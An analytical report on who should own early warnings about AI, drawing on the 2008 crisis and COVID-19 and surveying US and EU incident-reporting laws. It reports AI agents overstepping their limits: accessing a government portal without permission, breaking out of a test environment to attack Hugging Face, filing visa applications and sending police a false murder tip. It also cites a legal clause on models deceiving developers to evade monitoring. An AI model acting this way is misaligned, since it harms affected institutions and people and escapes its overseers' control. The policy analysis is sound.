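# Who should own early warnings about AI: the proposals and their financial and pandemic precedents

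## Unanswered warnings before 2008, before COVID-19 and in AI

Governments and companies often learn of a danger before it causes harm, and often do little about it. Federal investigators, property appraisers and economists warned of trouble in American finance years before the 2008 crisis. International panels warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic before COVID-19 appeared at the end of 2019. Critics now make a similar complaint about artificial intelligence. In 2026 it emerged that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, had acted on outside computer systems without permission. The agents belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, and the organisations that ran the affected systems sometimes learned of the activity only months later.

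Several proposals, most of them American, would make a specific body accountable for such warnings. One would send every report to a single office. Others would set a legal deadline for a reply, name a lead agency, create a council of regulators or a preparedness office, or publish each warning alongside the response. The financial crisis and the pandemic are the closest tests of these designs, because their outcomes are known and official inquiries have traced who knew what beforehand.

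### Signals, incidents and forecasts

An early-warning signal is information that a serious harm may be coming, available while there is still time to act. An incident is a harm or breach that has already happened or is under way. A forecast is a statement about what will probably happen, and it need not rest on new observations.

Mortgage lending before 2008 shows the difference between a signal, an incident and a forecast. Clayton Holdings, a Connecticut firm, checked samples of home loans for the banks that were buying them. Between January 2006 and June 2007 it rejected 28% of the loans it reviewed, and the banks accepted 39% of those anyway, according to *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. Clayton's figures were a signal because they showed loans failing the stated lending standards before most of the losses occurred. The collapse of two Bear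 Stearns hedge funds in June 2007 was an incident. A claim that national house prices would fall by a fifth within three years would have been a forecast.

Warning signs are usually easier to read afterwards. Vicki Beal, a Clayton vice president, testified that a high rate of accepting rejected loans did not itself prove anything wrong, because a bank that tightens its guidelines will see more rejections and may reasonably accept more of those loans on a second look. Clayton's president, Keith Johnson, told the Commission that he had offered the firm's results to the credit rating agencies, whose grades investors relied on. By his account the agencies, which were free to decline, thought the data "great" but did not want it, presumably because lower ratings would have lost them business.

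An incident can also be a signal. A breach that does little harm may be evidence that a much worse one is possible, which is the main reason the AI cases of 2026 matter.

### Before 2008

In September 2004 Chris Swecker, head of the criminal division of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), said that mortgage fraud had "the potential to be an epidemic". Credit Writedowns' *FBI warns of mortgage fraud ‘epidemic’* preserves a CNN story in which he compared the possible damage to the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, which cost taxpayers $132 billion. Three weeks later he repeated the warning to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives.

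Swecker (2004) warned in his prepared statement that if mortgage fraud became systemic, it would put financial institutions at risk and hurt the stock market. He explained that lenders sold their mortgages to investors, but when a fraudulent loan defaulted, the lender often had to buy it back under a repurchase agreement and was left with an asset that paid nothing. Enough such loans would reduce the lender's reserves, profits and capital. He said that 80% of reported fraud losses involved industry insiders. He asked Congress to require the whole mortgage industry to report fraud and to protect those who reported it from legal consequences.

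No one was required to respond to Swecker. Legislators did not adopt the reporting requirement, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recorded Swecker's account that officials at the FBI, the Justice Department or the White House budget office cut his requests for money. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, partly confirmed this, saying the bureau "didn't get what we had requested". Alberto Gonzales, attorney general for part of the period, told the Commission that terrorism and violent crime were higher priorities. By 2007 about 100 agents worked on mortgage fraud, compared with roughly 1,000 on bank fraud during the savings and loan crisis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI saw threat of loan crisis*. Swecker also said that he had no contact during his tenure with banking regulators, who could have changed how banks lent. One of them, the Federal Reserve, had the power to set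 mortgage standards but did not use it.

The Justice Department gave a different account in written answers to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), listing what it and the FBI had done after the warning. A national operation in 2004 led to charges against more than 150 people for bank fraud of all kinds, with losses above $3 billion. Another, in the second half of 2005, produced 156 indictments for mortgage fraud. A third, in 2008, involved 406 defendants. The department added that more staff worked on bank and securities fraud combined than in 2001, though fewer agents worked on white-collar crime overall.

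The FBI's warning did get a response, from people whose job was to prosecute individuals. Their response was small compared with the $2.5 trillion in mortgages that the industry expected to write in 2004, and the department conceded that it had no estimate of how many mortgages were tainted by fraud. More importantly, prosecution addressed only half of Swecker's warning. The other half concerned banks and markets, and no official who received it was required to decide whether he was right.

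Property appraisers delivered a petition to an even vaguer destination, "Washington officials" in the words of the Commission's report. About 11,000 appraisers signed it between 2000 and 2007, complaining that lenders were blacklisting honest appraisers and giving work to those who would hit a desired price. New Economic Perspectives' *Two sentences that explain the crisis* (2013) quotes the report's account as proof that the crisis was easy to prevent, which is too strong, because the petition was an allegation from an interested profession and a regulator would still have had to investigate it and then order lenders to stop. But the petition was specific, came from people who saw the practice at first hand, and had thousands of signatures, so officials had good reason to investigate.

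In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* to central bankers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Rajan argued that investment managers earn a great deal when they beat their rivals and lose comparatively little when they fail, which gives them reason to take "tail risks". These are bets that pay a little extra in most years and lose heavily in rare ones, and the extra return looks like skill until the bad year comes. Managers also have reason to copy one another, since a manager who loses money alongside everyone else is seldom fired. Many institutions may then suffer the same losses at once, and banks may be unable to supply the cash that markets need to absorb them. Rajan thought a catastrophic meltdown had become more likely, though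 the probability was still small. He suggested that managers keep part of their pay invested in the funds they ran.

Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, replied as the invited discussant, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, attacked the paper's premise from the floor. Bank supervisors were in the audience, but they were not required to do more than debate the paper. Rajan's paper is also close to the line between signal and forecast. He identified a mechanism and supported it with evidence on pay and risk, but he did not name a date or a firm.

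The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable, that leaders in finance and government ignored or discounted the warning signs, and that regulators had "ample power in many arenas" that they chose not to use. Six of the ten commissioners supported these conclusions. The other four dissented, and three of them put much more weight on a credit bubble that stretched across many countries.

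Officials who discounted the warnings before 2008 may have made an honest mistake. In June 2005 the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee heard five presentations on housing and mortgages. One presenter argued that the national mortgage system "might bend but will likely not break", and most members judged the danger to financial institutions moderate. House prices had risen faster in Britain and Spain than in the United States, and Canada later had a strong rise followed by only a mild fall. But Richard Brown, chief economist of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, had written that the boom could end in a "systemic bust" if credit or economic conditions worsened. If a rule had forced the Federal Reserve to answer Brown or Rajan in writing, its reply might well have been careful, reasoned and wrong. But others could have challenged its reasoning two years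 before the losses came.

### Before and early in COVID-19

The warnings before the pandemic were more formal and were addressed to governments by name or by office. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank convened in 2018, published *A World at Risk* in September 2019, about three months before the first reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. The Board described a real threat of a fast-moving respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. It asked heads of government to commit money and appoint a national coordinator with authority over preparedness, and it set targets for September 2020, by which time the pandemic was in its ninth month. Governments were not required to reply.

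The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response was an inquiry requested by WHO's member states in 2020 and led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf. In *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), it found that eleven high-level panels and commissions had made recommendations on preparedness in sixteen reports since the 2009 influenza pandemic. Governments and international bodies never carried out most of those recommendations.

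The Board's report, like Rajan's paper, dealt with general probabilities, but WHO's warning of 30 January 2020 concerned a particular virus that was already spreading. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a public health emergency of international concern, the highest alert available to him under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting and responding to outbreaks. Officials had confirmed fewer than 100 cases outside China. Reporting failures in Wuhan had already caused delays, and the Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, when the advisory committee first met and was divided. The declaration still came early enough for most countries to prepare.

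Every state that had joined the Regulations received the declaration, but the treaty defines the recommendations that accompany a declaration as non-binding advice. Most governments waited. The Independent Panel called February 2020 a lost month, in which many countries could have organised testing, contact tracing and supplies but chose to watch instead. Governments seem to have responded more to WHO's description of the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March than to the declaration, although the word "pandemic" has no legal force under the Regulations.

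This is the clearest of the historical cases for a duty to respond, because the warning's sender, recipient and date are beyond dispute. But the lack of such a duty cannot fully explain slow responses, because South Korea, Singapore and Vietnam received the same non-binding advice and acted on it quickly. Recent experience of SARS or MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, had given their officials plans and a reason to use them, which a treaty clause would not have done.

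### Three AI cases of 2026

Swecker, Rajan and the Monitoring Board all gave their warnings in public or to officials, and the warnings went unanswered. But in two of the three AI cases, the information stayed inside the company for weeks before anyone outside could act on it. The table gives the dates and includes a false police tip that Anthropic discovered in the same review as the visa forms.

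| Case | Event | Developer identifies it | Affected body learns of it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, by email | 24 September, by the prime minister |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Before the developer did | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| US visa applications (Anthropic) | One in May 2026; 19 in August of 2025 or 2026 | In a review begun in July | 8 October | October |
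| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | October |

The Medicare case has the fullest record. An OpenAI agent assigned to research spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives an hour-by-hour account from documents that the government tabled in parliament. These place the breach between four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. The documents are the better evidence, and their date fits the 84 days that OpenAI took to notify the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

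For up to 55 of those 84 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Its security team had documented the access by 12 August, in a review of past activity begun after the Hugging Face attack, but the company took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable when a company is sifting billions of agent runs, but four weeks is hard to justify on that ground alone, since OpenAI could have sent a provisional notice and corrected it later.

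The government then lost more time. OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff opened that inbox once a day, and Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, said it attracted hoaxes. They read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and reported it to the national cyber security centre the same day. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Officials were not confident they understood what the agent had been doing until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the matter public two days later.

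Albanese blamed OpenAI for the delay and for how it gave notice, and said its chief executive, Sam Altman, had accepted that the company's protocols fell short. The harm was slight, since the portal held aggregate figures and the government found no sign that personal records were exposed. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, was nonetheless concerned that the agent had acted without being asked, and called the episode "a warning" about technology built without safeguards.

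By contrast, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reported the attack on it before OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that they were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The attribution came a week after the attack ended, compared with 55 days in the Medicare case. Hugging Face's public disclosure gave OpenAI a reason to search its own records. The Medicare access had happened a month earlier but was discovered only through the wider review that followed.

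Anthropic's disclosure came last. A model under test had filled in 20 applications for American visas on a live State Department website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic told officials on 8 October, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). PJ Media and HuffPost Greece both date one application to May 2026 but differ on the other 19. PJ Media, an opinion site, cites a State Department official for August 2025. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* gives August 2026, drawing on Anthropic's own post and the Washington Post. The department therefore heard about those 19 either nearly fourteen months or about two months after they were filled in.

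On 18 July, another of Anthropic's Claude models sent Philadelphia police an invented lead about an unsolved murder, but a spam filter stopped it. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later and told the police nine days after that. A deadline that starts only when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened those 72 days, which were most of the delay.

Anthropic had been reviewing its tests since July, starting with cybersecurity tests and then covering any in which a model could have reached the internet. It notified the White House and every affected agency, The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports, and on 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force formed that week, told developers that such notification was mandatory. By November, CNA reported, AI companies had disclosed a series of such episodes,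 often weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them.

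## What it means to own a warning

A notification rule like the one the Super Intelligence Force announced in October 2026 binds the company that sends a warning. Unless another rule binds the recipient, officials may leave the warning unread, pass it to another office or decide that it is someone else's responsibility. A comparison of the proposals for AI warnings therefore has to specify what each would require the receiving body to do.

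### Five functions

The owner of a warning is a body that must receive it, assess it, decide how to respond, act on it or refer it, and account for its own actions.

A body that owns a warning has staff who watch the channel, log what arrives and can say later when they read it. Someone with the right expertise judges whether the warning is credible, how bad the harm could be and how much time remains. The body then chooses a response, which may be to do nothing, and records its choice and reasons. It acts using its own powers, or refers the matter to a body that has the necessary powers and stays responsible until that body accepts it. Finally, it explains how it handled its warnings, including those it dismissed, to someone outside who can criticise or penalise it.

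A body may do some or all of this without owning the warning. Swecker's FBI division did so with mortgage fraud, but nobody owned the wider danger to banks.

### Mailboxes, coordinators, czars and regulators

Many public bodies perform some of the five functions. The table gives the usual position, though individual bodies vary.

| Body | Receives | Assesses | Decides | Acts or refers | Accounts |
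|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Yes | No | No | Forwards at best | No |
| Coordinator | If agencies share | Yes | No | Refers | To whoever appointed it |
| Czar | If agencies share | Yes | Advises the president | Refers | To the president |
| Regulator | Within its remit | If it chooses | If it chooses | Gives orders within its remit | For its actions, less often for inaction |
| Owner | Must | Must | Must | Must | Must, including for inaction |

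OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to a public inbox, which could receive a message without anyone having to judge what it meant for the government as a whole.

A coordinator brings agencies together and tracks their work, but the agencies keep their own powers and budgets. The coordinator also depends on them for information. Australia's national cyber security coordinator, for example, could do nothing about the Medicare breach for the nine days before hearing of it.

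"Czar" is an informal American title for a coordinator who has the president's backing. Richard Clarke was the counter-terrorism czar under Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, and MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* gives his formal title as national coordinator for security, infrastructure protection and counter-terrorism. According to Yellin (2017), in *Cautioning Against Catastrophe*, Clarke warned the White House about Al Qaeda before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but officials there ignored him. That account introduces a radio programme about Clarke's own book, so it gives his side. It still illustrates the weakness of the job, because Clarke had access and expertise but had to persuade other people to make the decisions.

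A regulator comes closest to owning a warning because it can give orders. But its orders reach only the firms and subjects in its remit, and it can often set a warning aside without explanation. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff paper *Role of Federal Reserve in Bank Supervision and Regulation* (2010) lists four federal agencies that between them supervised American banks and savings institutions. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervised 5,116, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency 1,565, the Federal Reserve 862 and the Office of Thrift Supervision 780. Each agency could act against unsound loans at the institutions it supervised. No single agency was responsible for a warning about the whole mortgage market, although the Federal Reserve had one power that applied to every mortgage lender.

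### The case for an owner

The argument for giving warnings an owner has four steps:

1. Credible warnings existed before the harm.
2. They failed because nobody had to act on them.
3. Naming an owner changes what gets done.
4. The gain exceeds the cost of false alarms and of relying on one body.

The easiest step to support is that warnings existed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission rejected the view, common on Wall Street and in Washington, that nobody could have foreseen the crisis. It had interviewed more than 700 witnesses and held 19 days of public hearings, according to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*. Nancy Zirkin (2009), testifying to Congress for the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights, a coalition of American campaign groups, quoted an official whose consumer fraud lawyers had predicted the wave of foreclosures years before it made headlines.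 The official raised the danger at a meeting with federal regulators around 2007.

But an inquiry that starts with a disaster and works backwards will nearly always find someone who predicted it. Such inquiries leave out the equally confident warnings that were not followed by a disaster, so they cannot show how easily an official at the time could have picked out the right ones. The claim is strongest for warnings based on facts others could check, such as Clayton's rejected loans or the confirmed infections behind WHO's January 2020 declaration.

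### The Federal Reserve's unused power

The claim that warnings failed because nobody had to act is much harder to defend. The strongest evidence against it is that one regulator heard the warnings, had the power to respond and did very little for fourteen years.

Congress passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act in 1994, after hearings on lenders who were stripping homeowners of the value in their homes. The Act's restrictions covered high-cost refinancing and home improvement loans but not loans for buying a home, according to Federal Reserve History, the central bank's historical website. But another clause gave the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors much wider power to write rules. In its later notice of the rule, the Federal Reserve described the clause as covering unfair or deceptive practices in connection with mortgage loans generally, as well as abusive practices in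 refinancing.

The Board made little use of this power. It fined Citigroup for lending violations after Citigroup had bought a large subprime lender, which made loans to people with weak credit records. But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the Board "only minimally revised the rules". The Board proposed a broad rule in December 2007. The final version contained seven new restrictions or requirements, some for higher-priced loans only and others for every mortgage on a borrower's main home. Staff asked the governors to approve it on 14 July 2008. By then, as Zirkin pointed out, many subprime lenders had collapsed.

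The Board wrote the rule quickly once it began. Mortgage bankers were commenting on a possible rule in August 2007, and the Board had the final version ready eleven months later. At roughly that pace, a rule begun after Swecker's warning of September 2004 could have been ready in the second half of 2005, before Clayton drew the loan samples it reported to the Commission.

Zirkin called the delay inexplicable, but there are at least three explanations, and none of them is that the Federal Reserve lacked authority.

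Regulators may have thought the danger was small. The official whom Zirkin quoted said the regulators at the meeting "did not share my concerns", and added that Wall Street was still making money on mortgage-backed securities. This fits the moderate view of the risks that the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee took in June 2005. A duty to act on serious warnings does little if the official in charge sincerely believes a warning is not serious.

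**Incentives.** Patricia McCoy (2009), a law professor who testified to Congress, described bank regulation before the crisis as a "race to the bottom". A lender could often choose its supervisor by choosing its type of licence, so a strict agency risked losing banks to a lenient one. McCoy's explanation works for ordinary supervision but is less convincing for the Board's 1994 power, because a rule under the 1994 Act would have covered all mortgage lenders, whichever agency supervised them. Industry pressure is a more likely incentive here. As late as August 2007, the Mortgage Bankers Association urged the Board to use its power "surgically and in a targeted manner", according to *MBA Encourages Fed to Use HOEPA Authority* (Jackson, 2007). A letter from 2007 cannot explain why the Board had held back since 1994, but it indicates what the industry would have said earlier.

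The Federal Reserve preferred to judge lending practices case by case. In American Banker's *The Fed's Record on Abusive Loans*, critics attacked this preference, and Deborah Goldstein of the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, called for a rule defining unfair and deceptive practices. Such a rule would have bound every lender, not just the one in an enforcement case, although judging case by case is defensible because a general rule can stop harmless loans along with harmful ones.

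Those who argue that warnings need an owner reply that a power to act is not a duty to act. The Federal Reserve could ban abusive terms, but nobody could make it do so. The wording of the law complicates this reply, because the U.S. Code then stated that the Board "shall prohibit" the practices in question, which reads as a duty. The Federal Reserve described the clause both ways. Its *Request for comment on changes to Regulation Z* (2007) used "responsibility", while a staff memo (2008) seven months later used "authorized". The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* argued that Congress had required action all along, and that the Board had ignored repeated concerns from borrowers, state regulators and advocates.

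The reply still holds in a narrower form. The Board had to prohibit only practices it had itself found unfair, deceptive or abusive, and the clause set no date for a finding, so the Board decided whether its duty had begun. Had Congress also given the Board six months to answer each well-documented complaint from a state regulator, with either a rule or a written finding that the practice was fair, a sceptical Board would probably have issued the finding. Its critics would then have had a document to dispute in 2004 or 2005. The lack of an enforceable duty therefore explains why the Board could hold its doubts for years without defending them in writing, though it does not explain the doubts themselves.

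Even a prompt rule might not have prevented the crisis. R Street (2016), a free-market think tank, contrasted the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which blamed too little government intervention, with the two dissents. In one, three commissioners blamed many interacting causes. If they were right, a ban on abusive loans would have removed only one cause. In the other, Peter Wallison argued that the government had intervened too much, which would make a stronger owner inside government the wrong remedy.

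### Whether naming an owner changes anything

The nearest thing to a test of a new owner came after the crisis. Zirkin and McCoy both testified in favour of a single agency for consumer finance, and Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. In 2013 the Bureau issued a rule under the 1994 Act that tightened federal oversight of mortgages, according to Duke University's *A Primer on the 1994 Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act*. The Bureau acted within three years of its creation, while the Federal Reserve had taken fourteen years to use its power broadly.

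Two other things had changed. Few officials after 2008 needed persuading that bad mortgages were dangerous, and Congress had written a deadline into the reform law. The law's new mortgage provisions would take effect when regulators issued their final rules, or 18 months after the transfer of powers if they had issued none, according to a note printed with the U.S. Code's *Requirements for certain mortgages*. A regulator that disagreed with a provision could no longer block it by doing nothing. The comparison therefore supports combining a new owner with a deadline, but it cannot separate their effects.

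Naming a responsible body has also sometimes made little difference. Clarke was clearly the official in charge of coordinating counter-terrorism, and the US health department had the lead on COVID-19 in early 2020 but responded slowly. Naming someone makes it easier to ask afterwards who was responsible, and officials who expect that question have a reason to act. But the effect is likely to be weak if the named body has no power or money of its own, or if nobody reviews its actions afterwards.

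### False alarms and reliance on one body

The last step of the argument is about costs. Suppose that responding to a warning costs *c* and, if the warning is right, prevents a share *e* of a harm *H*. If a proportion *p* of warnings are right, responding to all of them pays off when *p* × *e* × *H* is greater than *c*, so the break-even proportion is *c* / (*e* × *H*). For example, a response that costs $200 million and would prevent a tenth of a $50 billion loss pays off if more than 4% of warnings are right. At 4%, an owner would be wrong 24 times out of 25 and still break even.

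This favours cheap responses to very large dangers, such as demanding data or ordering an inspection. It gives much less support to expensive ones. A lending rule, for example, hurts honest borrowers who can no longer get a loan, and the Federal Reserve's notice of its own rule listed preserving responsible lending among its aims. The formula also omits the harm from false alarms. People who have responded to several may ignore the next warning, which lowers *e*. And nobody knows *p*, since few institutions keep a record of the warnings they rejected and what happened afterwards. An owner that had to account for its rejections would at least produce that record.

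A separate risk of relying on one body is that others may be unable to act if it doesn't. The Commission called the Federal Reserve's authority under the 1994 Act "unique", so when the Board held back, no other federal agency could write the same rule. Several owners with overlapping powers would reduce this risk, but each might then expect another to act.

### Clarke and Eddy's warning office

Clarke later proposed an institution of his own. In 2017 he and R. P. Eddy, who runs the business intelligence firm Ergo, published *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*. Cassandra was a princess in Greek myth who could foresee disaster but persuade nobody (The Washington Times, 2017). The book examines experts who predicted events such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident, then turns to seven possible future catastrophes, including pandemics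 and artificial intelligence.

From the past cases, Clarke and Eddy derived a "Cassandra coefficient", a list of 24 factors for judging whether decision-makers are wrongly ignoring a warning. They offered it as a guide for analysts rather than a formula. *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (Garber 2017), a review of their book in a US National Defense University journal, lists several of the factors, including "diffusion of responsibility", where each official assumes that the matter belongs to another. Naming an owner addresses this factor directly. An owner with time and expert staff could also help with two others, an overcrowded agenda and officials who do not understand the evidence. An owner would do little about the tendency to dismiss a possible disaster because nothing like it has happened before, since this comes from people's beliefs, which the owner's staff may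 share.

In their last chapter, Clarke and Eddy called for a National Warning Office in the White House to serve as the point of contact between agencies for identifying coming disasters. They grouped the possible responses under surveillance, hedging, mitigation and prevention, and wanted a communications strategy to persuade reluctant officials, budget-holders and the public. As Garber describes it, the office would receive and assess warnings and press others to act. Decisions would apparently stay with the agencies and the president, so the office would be a better-equipped coordinator rather than an owner.

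Garber made two objections that apply to the whole case for ownership. He said Clarke and Eddy did not explain how to rank the new dangers against the threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that already fill senior officials' time. He also said several agencies, including NASA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, already had experts working on the dangers in the book but were "starved for resources". If he was right, some warnings that seem to have no owner already have one that lacks money, and a new office would compete with it for the same funds.

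### Five questions, applied to the Medicare case

The functions and the objections to them can be turned into five questions for any proposed design:

1. Does it receive the warning?
2. Must it answer, and by when?
3. What can it order?
4. Who checks it?
5. Does it survive a change of government?

In the Medicare case, Services Australia received OpenAI's email reporting a "security vulnerability". The email contained two warnings. One was that a government portal had a hole in it, and the other was that an AI agent set to research medical spending had used the hole to reach non-public data. Services Australia was the right body to receive the first warning, but nobody had the job of receiving the second, although it concerned far more than one agency. The same agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information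 Age. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

Services Australia followed its own timetable for responding and took five days to confirm the vulnerability, which is reasonable for an ordinary software flaw. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The deadline would apply to the company that sends the report. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the review set no reporting rule or start date and created no new duty.

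The agency could order repairs to its own portal, and it started them before it had finished confirming the flaw, but it had no authority over how OpenAI tested its agents. Albanese has since promised an AI safety regulator. It could impose "significant penalties" on companies, according to the Reuters report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks such incidents. The government is also considering requiring companies to notify it rapidly of incidents and to allow independent evaluation of their models.

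Several bodies could check Services Australia, with mixed results. The Australian National Audit Office had earlier examined how the agency managed cyber incidents, and the agency agreed to 10 recommendations. FST's *National audit exposes cyber security failings among Govt entities* reported that the audit called for clearer responsibilities and time limits on investigations, both of which mattered again in September 2026. Parliament obtained the emails and text messages about the breach because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. The rapid review was a weaker check because the prime minister's department carried it out with a group of agencies that included Services Australia, and the government published the recommendations without the findings.

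No one in government was in a position to check OpenAI. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. Kwon also said that the company had learned to notify affected bodies before it had all the facts, and that it would welcome mandatory reporting. An owner that relies on the developer for facts would have a weak basis for any decision, however strong its powers.

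Albanese's government intends to introduce its AI bill in 2027. Until parliament passes a law, the planned regulator is only his commitment, which a successor could drop after a change of government, while the public inbox at Services Australia remains in place whoever wins the next election.

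## Who must be told of AI incidents now

When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in June 2026, California, where the company is based, already had a law on reporting AI incidents, but it probably did not cover the breach. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has its own rules, and since October 2026 the White House has said that developers must report to it too. Each arrangement names a body that developers must report to, but they differ over what counts as an incident and how quickly developers must report it. Most require little of that body once it has the report.

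### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A California Legislature analysis of the bill counts the 15 days from the incident itself, but the law counts them from discovery. This gives a developer much more time when it is slow to find the incident, as with the false police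 tip in Philadelphia.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
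4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The Medicare breach, the visa applications and the police tip injured nobody, so only the clause on deception could apply to them. A developer could reasonably conclude that an agent that entered a statistics portal had not made a catastrophe more likely. The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case, because OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment to carry it out. But OpenAI would still have been the first to judge whether the law applied.

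SB 53 also requires some reporting before any harm occurs. Large frontier developers (with annual revenue above $500 million) must send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are the closest thing in the law to an early warning. The Office must keep them confidential and limit access to staff with a specific need to know, but the law does not require it to respond to them.

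The Office must review incident reports from developers and may review those from members of the public. It may also pass reports to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. But SB 53 sets no deadline for the review and gives the Office no power to order a developer to change anything. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, including a failure to report.

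The Legislature is the main check on the Office. From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report must be anonymous and aggregated to protect trade secrets and security details. Legislators may therefore learn how many warnings arrived but not whether the Office handled a particular one well.

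### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite much of it to match California's law. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, even if they only reasonably believe that one has occurred. Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty limited to definite incidents, but legislative leaders won the tighter rule in negotiations, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The reasonable-belief test may matter more than the shorter period. A developer with good reason to believe a reportable incident had happened could not delay the start of the 72 hours by saying, as OpenAI did in the Medicare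 case, that it was still validating the facts.

The event would still have to be a reportable incident. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version adopted some of California's key definitions. A breach that harmed nobody would therefore probably fall outside New York's law too.

Developers must report incidents to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banking and insurance. The original bill gave the attorney general access to developers' unredacted safety plans, but the final version put the new office in charge of the law and of receiving developers' reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The choice makes sense, since the department already requires the banks and insurers it licenses to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours.

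The office must set up a reporting channel for developers and the public. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, a report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The office will also assess large developers and issue annual reports, Government Technology reported, and the attorney general can sue companies that break the law.

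New York's office has one clear advantage over California's because it can write rules. It could use them to specify how quickly it will assess a report or what it will ask a developer to do next. The Act does not require it to do either, and a federal effort to limit state regulation of AI could affect both states' laws.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

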